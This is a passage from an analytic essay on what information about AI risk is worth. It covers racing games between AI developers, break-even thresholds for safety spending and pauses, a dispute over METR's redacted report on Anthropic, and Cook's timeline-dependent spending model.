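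All of these arguments assume that people can at least list what might happen. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) doubts this for the most advanced AI, and calls the problem deep ambiguity. Doctors testing a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like. With AI, some of the possible harms have not occurred to anyone. The paper proposes that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios, that insurance underwriters then independently estimate their probabilities and costs, and that both groups repeat the exercise regularly. American insurers already do something similar for a government terrorism programme, which has asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb spreading radioactive caesium across Atlanta. The paper accepts that its method cannot remove deep ambiguity altogether.

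The formulas for EVPI and EVSI average over a list of states, so they cannot value the discovery of a state that nobody has listed. The funder can add a "something else" column to its table, though it can only guess at the payoffs. Suppose it gives this column a probability of 0.1, keeps short and long timelines in their old proportions, and assumes that each action's payoff in the new column could be anything from 0 to 12. Building capacity is still the better choice, with at least 7.2 expected points against at most 6.96 for spending now. If the probability of "something else" is above about 0.12, spending now could be better, and identifying new scenarios might then change what the funder does.

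## When better forecasts make rivals worse off

Good's theorem covers one decision-maker in a world that doesn't react. Its proof works because someone who receives a signal can still take their old action and expect the same result on average. Rivals remove that guarantee because they may change their own behaviour if they see the signal too, or merely learn that someone else has it. The old action would then lead to a different result.

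Write *b*(*x*) for what the rival does when the signal is *x*. One step of the proof survives:

$$\max_a E_{\theta\mid x}\left[u(a,b(x),\theta)\right] \;\ge\; E_{\theta\mid x}\left[u(a^*,b(x),\theta)\right].$$

The next step fails because the right side, averaged over all signals, equals the original payoff of *a*\* only if the rival behaves as it did before the signal existed.

### Two developers and a public forecast

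In an invented game, two AI developers choose at the same time whether to be cautious or to rush. Both think there is a 30% chance that AGI is near.

| | AGI near | AGI far |
|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 6 each | 6 each |
| Both rush | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one rushes | 8 for the rusher, 1 for its rival | 4 for the rusher, 5 for its rival |

If the other developer is cautious, rushing has an expected payoff of 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.2, which is less than the 6 from caution. If the other developer rushes, caution has an expected payoff of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 5 = 3.8, which is more than the 3 from rushing. Caution is therefore better whatever the other developer does, so both choose it and get 6.

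Now suppose that a forecaster who is always right announces publicly whether AGI is near. If it is far, both developers stay cautious and get 6. If it is near, rushing gives a developer 8 instead of 6 against a cautious rival and 3 instead of 1 against one that rushes, so both rush and get 3. The average payoff is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 6 = 5.1, so the free forecast lowers each developer's average payoff by 0.9 points. Neither developer can avoid this loss by ignoring the forecast, because one that stays cautious while its rival rushes gets only 1.

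A less accurate forecast can do more damage. Both developers rush once their shared credence passes 0.5. A forecaster with 80% accuracy announces "near" 38% of the time, which raises the credence to about 0.63. The average payoff falls to about 4.9 because false alarms also start races. The loss is greatest, at nearly 1.3 points, when accuracy is just above 70%, while below 70% the forecast doesn't change what the developers do.

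If the developers began with a credence of 0.6 that AGI is near, the perfect forecast would help them. Both would already be rushing, for a payoff of 3 each. The forecast would make them cautious in the 40% of cases where AGI is far, raising their average payoff to 4.2. In this game, public news about timelines harms only developers who would otherwise have stayed cautious.

### Private value and social value

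If developer A alone gets the perfect forecast, it rushes when AGI is near and B stays cautious.

| Who gets the forecast | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| A only | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| Both | 5.1 | 5.1 |

The forecast is worth 0.6 points to A, entirely at the expense of B, who loses 1.5. For someone choosing on behalf of both developers, the EVPI is zero, because mutual caution gives the highest total whether AGI is near or far.

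If B already had the forecast, getting it would also raise A's payoff by 0.6, from 4.5 to 5.1. Each developer will therefore pay up to 0.6 for the forecast whatever the other does, and if both buy it, both end up worse off than if no forecaster existed. So an AI company's willingness to pay for timeline forecasts is poor evidence that the forecasts do any good overall.

A developer can be worse off if its rival knows it has a forecast, even if the rival never learns what the forecast is. Suppose a developer gets −3 instead of 1 when it is cautious, its rival rushes and AGI is near. Two uninformed developers who expect caution from each other can still get 6 each. But if B knows that A has the forecast, B expects A to rush whenever AGI is near. Caution would then give B 0.3 × (−3) + 0.7 × 6 = 3.3, and rushing would give it 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.7, so B rushes. A's average payoff is now 0.3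 × 3 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.4. A would be 1.6 points better off without the forecast, provided B knew A didn't have it.

### A race in which everyone knows the ranking

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) found a similar effect in a model of *n* teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When *μ* is large, capability affects who wins more than reducing safety does.

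Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s* = *es*. The price is an extra probability *ε* of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n*. In equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its choice alone, the two effects balance:

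$$\frac{es}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

up to the maximum of 1.

A team that knows only its own capability *x* takes more care if it is strong, because it will probably win anyway and a disaster would waste the victory. Its equilibrium safety is

$$s(x) = \frac{x}{e(n-1)+1},$$

again up to 1.

When every team knows every capability, safety depends on the capability gap Δ between the top two teams. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team could overtake by reducing its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it stayed behind. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader sets *s* to Δ/*e*, or to 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. If the top two teams are equally capable, the winner takes no precautions.

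For two teams, the model gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity *e* | Importance of capability *μ* | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Whether public knowledge is worse than private knowledge depends on enmity and *μ*. With private knowledge, the winner is reckless only if it is weak and its rivals are even weaker, and the chance that all *n* teams are weak shrinks in proportion to 1/*μ*ⁿ as *μ* grows. One close rival is enough to make the winner reckless when knowledge is public, and the chance of that shrinks only in proportion to 1/*μ*.

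The extra information hurts the teams as well as the public. Before anyone's capability is settled, each team's expected payoff is proportional to the chance of avoiding disaster. In the second row it is 0.5 if the teams know nothing, 0.33 if they know only their own capability and 0.29 if they know both capabilities.

Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to total ignorance, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. A laboratory that measures how fast its models are improving knows more than that, and can either keep the measurements private or publish them.

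### When knowing a rival's progress lowers risk

In that model, even the smallest lead wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, then

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i}+e^{mk_j}},$$

where *e* is now the base of natural logarithms and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss, and as *m* grows without limit the model turns into the earlier one.

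In this model, public information leads states to compete less when it shows a wide gap between them, but to cut back sharply on safety when it shows they are nearly level. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. For an enmity of 0.9 and a *μ* of 1.44, public information is safer than private information when the decisiveness *m* is below about 6, and riskier above that. At *m* = 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and one with a lead of 0.5 wins about 95% of the time. Total ignorance is never riskier than private information, but in the paper it is a lower bound on what real states know.

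The two kinds of information differ because states respond differently under each when luck matters more. A small lead then no longer guarantees victory, so two states that know they are level gain much less from cutting corners and quickly become more careful. With private information, most of the danger comes from weak states that suspect they are behind, and these states change their behaviour more slowly.

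Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases:

| | Small gap with a capable leader | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Race for intercontinental missiles: high risk |
| Public information | Space Race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

In 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles, and the United States built quickly to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. The paper suggests that openness about capabilities might have prevented the build-up. But even after learning this, the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so the mistaken estimate explains only the start of the build-up. The paper's four cases were chosen to illustrate its model, so they can't show how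 often the model holds.

Forecasts can affect decisiveness itself. The paper links it to states' expectations of how fast and how certain progress will be, and warns that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could needlessly raise the risk. A timelines forecast could therefore encourage corner-cutting by persuading both sides that a small lead will be enough, even if it reveals nothing about who is ahead.

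An experiment suggests that people respond to their position in a race much as these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found in 2026 that participants adjusted their choices to their opponent's previous move and to who was ahead, and that those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Players in a stylised game have much less at stake than a laboratory's managers, but the result is a reason to worry about published rankings, because a lower-ranked laboratory learns from them that it is losing.

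### Sharing discoveries and watching what rivals do

Publishing a ranking of laboratories doesn't change who leads, but publishing their discoveries might leave no leader. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, it takes 69 months and the probability is about 4%. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, they would all choose the slower pace without a rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added.

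Gan takes the 18-month and 75% inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model also assumes that computing power keeps growing at the same rate even when no laboratory can win a lead, although investors might then spend less. Gan acknowledges that real releases are late and incomplete, and that they reach foreign rivals. A laboratory that published alone would give away its findings and get nothing in return.

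*The IAEA Solution* considers a more limited exchange, in which a laggard stays out of the race to develop one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

Information about what a rival is doing can also favour caution. Suppose that, in the original two-developer game with only A holding the forecast, B can see A start to rush and respond before A gets ahead. B would infer that AGI is near and rush too, leaving A with 3. A gets 6 by staying cautious, so it no longer has a reason to exploit its forecast.

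That protection depends on how quickly B notices. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, and finds that the longer rivals take to see each other's internal capabilities, the more tempting it is to break a joint slowdown. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they can't monitor each other properly, they enter a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the other will stop first.

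### Facts about a shared danger

In the two-developer game, each developer learned from the forecast that it could gain at the other's expense. Evidence that rushing is dangerous works differently. Suppose both developers know AGI is near, so both rush and each expects a payoff of 3. They think rushing is equally likely to be dangerous or safe.

| | Rushing is dangerous | Rushing is safe |
|---|---|---|
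| Both cautious | 6 each | 6 each |
| Both rush | 0 each | 6 each |
| Only one rushes | 4 for the rusher, 1 for its rival | 12 for the rusher, 1 for its rival |

These payoffs average out to the ones in the earlier table for the case where AGI is near. If a public study settles whether rushing is dangerous, both developers are cautious when it is and rush when it is safe. Each gets 6 either way, so the study is worth 3 points to each. The size of the danger is also central in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where two firms that start level cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown when the hazard is low.

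If A alone learns the answer, its expected payoff is 3.5, because B keeps rushing even when rushing is dangerous. Sharing the finding would raise A's expected payoff to 6. With the timelines forecast, by contrast, A got 6.6 by keeping it secret and 5.1 if B had it too.

A also has a reason to lie. When rushing is safe, A would like B to think it dangerous, because B would then be cautious and A could rush alone for a payoff of 12. B should therefore discount any warning from A that it cannot check. Laboratories that want their rivals to believe their warnings need someone independent to examine the evidence, and the rivals need to see enough of that evidence to trust the examiner.

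### The evidence that Anthropic withheld

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic let METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, use internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with substantial uncertainty. Rivals could take this as a sign that Anthropic is pulling ahead, or that AI development is becoming harder for anyone to control.

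Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR was also free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed these confidential details because they could help other AI developers move faster.

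In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders need evidence to judge this disagreement about when a company should start to worry.

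On 27 November Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for the full version of the report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She called the material highly commercially sensitive and repeated that it could accelerate other developers, but accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title that day, said the refusal strengthened concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

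Anthropic's reason for the redactions is somewhat persuasive. Details of how a laboratory speeds up its research are more like instructions than a forecast, and a rival could use them to close the gap. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the most dangerous race is a decisive one between states that know they are level. Gan's more hopeful result applies only if every laboratory publishes. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders cannot tell which passages it withheld for which purpose.

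The redactions also can't prevent rivals from reacting to the main finding, which is already public. Rivals know that METR thinks Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, but they can't examine most of the evidence behind that view. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, which makes a second opinion more valuable. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the redactions as a condition of METR's access but supports a proposal by the writer Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

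Confidential disclosure would serve the public's need to know with less danger of helping competitors. A parliamentary committee does not build AI models, so showing it the evidence could speed up other developers only if the material leaked. The committee can press for regulation, and the regulation it thinks is needed may depend on whether METR's estimate is right. Anthropic's stated reason is therefore a much better argument against publishing the evidence than against showing it to Byrne's committee in confidence.

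## Break-even calculations for AI policy and spending

A break-even calculation gives the lowest probability of catastrophe at which spending on AI safety is worth the cost. A legislature deciding whether to fund that spending only needs to know whether the real probability is above this threshold. If every credible estimate is on the same side of the threshold, the legislature should make the same choice whichever estimate is right, and better estimates have no value for that choice.

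### The threshold rule

Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe without a proposed measure, *r* the fraction of that probability the measure would remove, *L* the loss from a catastrophe and *C* the cost of the measure. The measure reduces the expected loss by *prL*, so it is worth taking if

$$prL > C, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{C}{rL}.$$

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the threshold probability. The meteorologists' rule, C/L, is the special case where protection always works and *r* is 1.

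Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, applied the idea to doctors who can treat a patient, leave the patient alone or order a test first. The doctor should test only if the probability of disease is between two thresholds, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and do neither if it is below the lower one. Similarly, if buying the 80% forecast means giving up half a point of risk reduction, the charitable funder in the earlier examples should buy it only if the funder's credence in short timelines is between about 0.26 and 0.74.

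When regulators cannot estimate a rule's benefits, they use break-even analysis. They calculate how large the benefits would have to be to cover the costs and judge whether that is plausible. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make a similar argument for a $400 billion American programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They assume it would cut the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over a decade, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, and with a discount of 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

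The programme would therefore break even if it cut the risk by only 0.06 percentage points, which is about a one in 1,600 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is more realistic. They allow up to $10 billion of the budget for AI, and that part would break even with about a one in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. The weakest part of the argument is the size of the cut, which they base mainly on their own judgement. But they only have to defend the claim that the cut exceeds the small break-even figure, which is much easier than defending a specific estimate.

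### A measure that costs $900 per person

The US government generally values a statistical life at $10 million, and American income per head is about $86,000, according to a Stanford business school article by Gilson (2026). Suppose that a safety measure would cost each American $900 once, or about 1% of a year's income, and that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone. If the measure removes a tenth of the risk, the threshold is

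$$\frac{900}{0.1 \times 10{,}000{,}000} = 0.09\%.$$

A group of sceptical forecasters put the risk at 0.12%, and a more worried group put it at 20%. The break-even threshold is below both estimates, but if the measure removes only a hundredth of the risk, the threshold rises to 0.9%, which lies between them.

| Benefit per person | Risk is 0.12% | Risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Measure removes a tenth of the risk | $1,200 | $200,000 |
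| Measure removes a hundredth | $120 | $20,000 |

The cost is $900 per person in every case. Both groups should support the more effective measure, so finding out which of them is right would not change the decision. The dispute matters only for the less effective measure. A legislature that thinks each group equally likely to be right would adopt that measure, for an average benefit of about $10,000 per person. If it then learned that the sceptics were right, it would drop the measure, for a net saving of $780 per person. Since the legislature sees a 50% chance of this, settling the dispute in advance is worth $390 per person, or about $130 billion for the whole country.

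Research on effectiveness can also be valuable, but mostly to people who think the risk is low. Suppose a legislature accepts the 0.12% estimate and thinks the measure is equally likely to remove a tenth or a hundredth of the risk. The average benefit is $660 per person, which is less than the measure costs, so the legislature would reject it. Learning the true effectiveness is worth $150 per person, because half the time the legislature would find that the measure is worth $300 more than it costs. A legislature that accepts the 20% estimate would adopt the measure either way, so it would gain nothing from the research.

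Changing the assumptions could reverse the sceptics' support for the more effective measure, because 0.12% is not far above the 0.09% threshold. If the catastrophe would come ten years after the payment, discounting at 3% a year raises the threshold to 0.121%, and the sceptics should reject the measure. If the $900 is due every year for ten years, the threshold is about 0.9% before any discounting. Counting one future life for each present life, at equal value, halves the original threshold to 0.045%.

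### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, calculates the best level of spending instead of judging a single measure. In his model, a typical American divides their income between consumption and AI safety for a number of years, after which AI either kills everyone or does not. If they spend *x*, the probability of extinction is

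$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\delta_0 + \varphi\delta_0 e^{-\alpha x}.$$

Here *δ*₀ is the risk without spending, *φ* is the share of that risk that money can remove, and *α* measures how effective the spending is. The best *x* is where another dollar spent on safety is worth as much as another dollar of consumption.

In the baseline case, Jones assumes a 1% risk that arrives in ten years, values a life at $10 million (about 180 years of consumption), and gives no weight to future generations. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

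| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

The results depend most on the size of the risk, how much of it spending can remove, and whether the calculation counts future people. More effective spending can lower the best budget, because the same reduction in risk takes less money. In 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, the best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them, mostly when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

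These percentages seem too high for the inputs. In slides from August 2025, Jones says that in the baseline, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's GDP is about $86,000 per person. The model appears to use ten years of spending to calculate the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption to calculate the cost.

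In the baseline, charging for all ten years has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. Optimal spending is then zero in every row of the table except the one that counts a future generation, where it is about 4.9% of GDP. The risk needed to justify any spending in the baseline rises from about 0.24% to about 2.4%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, optimal spending in the corrected model is again 8.3% of GDP. The case for very large budgets therefore depends heavily on whether it is right to accept the researchers' estimates or to put the risk at 1% and count only people alive today.

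In a later version, a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers. He repeated this figure to Gilson in January 2026, when 1% of US GDP was more than $310 billion, or about $900 per American.

In his conference remarks, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari also questions whether safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk also affect that pace. He adds that people learn about the danger while deciding how far to adopt AI. A model with one payment and one moment of danger doesn't include the option of waiting to see what the first few years of spending achieve.

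### How much risk to accept for growth

An earlier model by the same economist starts from the opposite question. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-off risk of killing everyone. If *U* is the total welfare of everyone alive now and later, society should use the AI as long as the risk is below

$$\delta^* = 1 - \frac{U(\text{without AI})}{U(\text{with AI})}.$$

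The threshold depends heavily on risk aversion, which here means how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

| Risk aversion | AI only speeds up growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With a risk aversion of 2 or more, higher consumption can improve life only up to a limit. Even an AI that immediately made consumption infinite would raise the thresholds in the first column only to 7.1% and 2.6%. This limit doesn't apply to longer lives. Someone who might die of cancer or be killed by AI can trade one risk directly against the other, so a cure justifies a much larger gamble than a higher income does.

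Putting more weight on the future can raise or lower the threshold. With infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, a lower discount rate reduces the threshold from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI has no effect on death rates, because extinction destroys more of what people value. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the threshold from 30% to 91%, because many future generations would also live longer. Two people who both care about the distant future could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same estimate of AI risk if they disagree about how AI will affect death rates.

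In a simpler version of the model, society chooses how many years to run the AI, and each year carries the same risk of extinction. A year of life is worth about six years' consumption, so AI that adds 10% to consumption is worth starting only if the annual risk is below 10%/6, or about 1.7%. With the lowest risk aversion, society should run the AI for 40 years if the annual risk is 1%, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. At 2% it should not start at all, so an estimate that distinguished 1% from 2% would be very valuable.

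Growiec and Prettner (2025) compare a wider range of futures in *The Economics of p(doom)* and are more cautious. They find that a benevolent planner with realistic risk aversion may prefer not to develop transformative AI if the risk of extinction cannot be reduced to zero. Houlden (2024) extends the growth model to let the economy also grow without AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

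### When a pause breaks even

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence ended ageing. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

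Neither figure is a threshold for a temporary pause, because someone who pauses can still launch later. In Bostrom's model of delay, about 2.5% of people die each year while they wait, but safety research makes the eventual launch safer. Another year of waiting increases life expectancy if

$$\text{fall in risk over the year} > 2.5\% \times (1-\text{risk}) - \frac{1}{1{,}400}.$$

If launching carries a 20% risk, delaying it for a year of research is worthwhile only if the research lowers the risk by at least about 1.9 percentage points. If the risk is 80%, a fall of about 0.4 points is enough, because those who die waiting would have been less likely to survive the launch. At a risk of 80%, a person would still launch if the only alternative were never launching, but would wait if they could expect even slow progress on safety.

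These calculations value every year of life equally and count only people alive today. Häggström criticises the exclusion of future generations. Counting them makes extinction a much greater loss relative to the deaths during a pause, so a smaller improvement in safety would justify waiting.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, ignores ageing and asks when a pause makes catastrophe less likely. A short pause does so if

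$$mA > w,$$

where *m* is the proportion of later danger that a month of safety research removes, *A* is the danger still ahead, and *w* is the danger from keeping the current model running for a month. *A* adds up the monthly danger, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*A*). The condition assumes that development afterwards continues exactly as it would have done.

The example uses the AI Futures Project's scenario of an 18-month takeoff with a 75% probability of catastrophe. At the start, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.39 and *w* is 0.002, so a pause would reduce the risk even if safety research were forty times less productive than assumed. Towards the end, the current model is dangerous and there is less danger left to prevent, so after month 15.9 a pause with the usual amount of safety research would make catastrophe more likely.

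Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these units. Gan gets a figure by assuming that the project's proposed safety regime, which would cut the probability of catastrophe to 40%, works like a 12-month pause. The case for an early pause holds even if that figure is far off, but a more ambitious policy could fail. Suppose a government promises to keep the danger below about 1.6% a month for each of three companies and to delay no stage of development by more than a year. The government cannot keep both promises under any policy if research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, and the policy Gan works out in detail requires at least 69%. Studying how productive safety research is would therefore help a government considering such promises much more than one deciding whether an early pause would reduce the risk.

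### How likely anyone is to cross the threshold

A threshold shows how far a belief would have to move to change a decision, but not how likely it is to move that far. The $900 measure that removes a hundredth of the risk has a threshold of 0.9%. To cross it, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 7.6 in favour of catastrophe, and someone at 20% would need evidence with a ratio of at least 27 against it. A funder that offers prizes for arguments that move its credence past a stated threshold also has to guess how likely such arguments are to exist.

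If a study raised the sceptic's credence from 0.12% to 2%, the measure would be worth $1,100 per person more than it costs. The sceptic's possible credences after the study must average 0.12%, so a rise to 2% can happen at most 6% of the time, and the study is worth at most $66 per person. If the study has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing that result and otherwise leaves the decision unchanged, it is worth $1.10 per person.

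## Calculations of what sharper AI timelines are worth

How fast a funder should spend depends on when it expects AGI. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) calculates what a funder would gain by correcting a mistaken belief about that date. Cook compares a medium timeline model, which was the Metaculus community forecast at the time, with a short one that puts AGI much sooner.

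| | 25% chance of AGI by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short model | 2025 | 2027 | 2030 |
| Even mixture of the two | 2026 | 2030 | 2041 |
| Medium model | 2030 | 2039 | 2060 |

A funder with credence *p* in the short model has a best spending schedule, *S*ₚ, for its mixture of the two. Suppose it then thinks harder and its credence changes to *p*′. Cook measures the gain as

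$$U(S_{p'}\mid p') - U(S_p\mid p'),$$

the utility of the new schedule minus that of the old one, with both judged by the new credence. The gain cannot be negative, because *S*ₚ′ is by definition the best schedule at *p*′.

### The spending model

The schedules come from a model that Cook had built earlier with Guillaume Corlouer. A single funder controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk, about $4 billion in 2022. Each year it spends some on research, which covers technical knowledge and trained researchers, and some on influence over the companies and governments that will shape AGI. It saves the rest, and the savings grow by 20% a year at first and by 8.5% eventually. With *M* for money, *R* for the stock of research, and *x* for yearly spending on research or influence,

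$$\dot M = rM - x_R - x_I, \qquad \dot R = x_R^{0.3} - 0.03R.$$

The exponent of 0.3 means doubling the research budget produces only 23% more new research, and the last term means about 3% of existing research goes out of date each year. Influence follows a similar equation, but half of it fades in less than three years, and competition from other groups makes it more expensive over time.

Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the probability that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. If *Q*(*t*) is that probability for AGI arriving in year *t*, and *f*(*t*) is the timeline distribution, utility is

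$$U = \int_0^\infty Q(t)\,f(t)\,e^{-dt}\,dt.$$

Utility is the probability that AGI goes well, discounted at a rate *d* of 2% a year, mainly to allow for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. In Cook's middle case for difficulty, AGI arriving in 2022 would have had a 10% chance of going well.

The best spending schedule depends heavily on timelines. In Cook and Corlouer's middle case, funders should spend about 30% of the money a year from 2022 to 2030 if the median date for AGI is 2030, but only about 12% if it is 2040. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were actually spending at most 3%.

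The economist Philip Trammell thought this approach was largely on the right track for someone who could allocate the whole AI safety budget without affecting what AI developers and others did. A funder that controls only part of the budget has to anticipate how the others will respond, which turns the problem into a game that soon becomes too complicated to solve. Trammell also found mistakes that he considered large enough to make the model's numbers unreliable. One made the value of spending after a late warning that AGI was imminent depend on the units in which the modeller counted money. Cook replied that this mistake did not affect the main results, because they left out spending after a warning, but had not yet worked through the other mistakes.

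### Correcting a mistaken belief

Cook reports four utilities for the middle case.

| | Short model is right | Medium model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Best schedule for the short model | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Best schedule for the medium model | 0.178 | 0.172 |

A funder that was sure of medium timelines and then became sure of short ones would raise its utility by 20%, from 0.178 to 0.213. A funder that was wrongly sure of short timelines would raise its utility by 35%, from 0.127 to 0.172, if it changed its mind. It would otherwise have spent early and lost years of growth on its savings.

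According to the summary at the top of Cook's post, a funder gains 40% by moving from medium to short timelines and 20% by moving the other way. The two directions appear to be reversed, since the detailed results and Cook's discussion of them both indicate that people who are very confident in short timelines have the most to gain.

A second version of the model replaces money with capacity, which includes people, skills and trust. The funder can let capacity grow or use it up on direct work, which Cook calls crunching. Correcting a mistaken belief in medium timelines raises utility by 18%, from 0.113 to 0.134, and correcting a mistaken belief in short timelines raises it by 45%, from 0.148 to 0.217. Crunching too early is a worse mistake than spending money too early because capacity grows faster than savings.

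These gains come from complete reversals of opinion. Cook found little or no gain when a funder's credence changed by less than 10 percentage points, and very little even when it moved between 40% and 60%. This fits the earlier result that the first small amount of information is often worth nothing.

### From corrected mistakes to an expected value

A funder that is certain of short timelines would calculate an EVPI of zero because it sees no chance of being corrected, even though correcting its view would gain it 35% if it were wrong. Cook does not weight each gain by the probability that the correction is needed, but the four utilities are enough to estimate the EVPI roughly.

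A funder that has a credence of 0.5 in each model and can choose only between the two schedules in the table would get an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.178 + 0.5 × 0.172 = 0.175 from the schedule for medium timelines and 0.170 from the schedule for short timelines. Knowing which model was right would raise its expected utility to 0.5 × 0.213 + 0.5 × 0.172 = 0.1925, so the EVPI is 0.0175, or a tenth of the funder's expected utility without that knowledge. The two schedules have equal expected utility at a credence of 0.045/(0.035 + 0.045), or about 56%, in short timelines.

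| Credence in short timelines | Better of the two schedules | EVPI, at most | Share of utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Medium | 0.0035 | 2% |
| 25% | Medium | 0.0088 | 5% |
| 50% | Medium | 0.0175 | 10% |
| 56% | Tie | 0.0197 | 11% |
| 75% | Short | 0.0113 | 6% |
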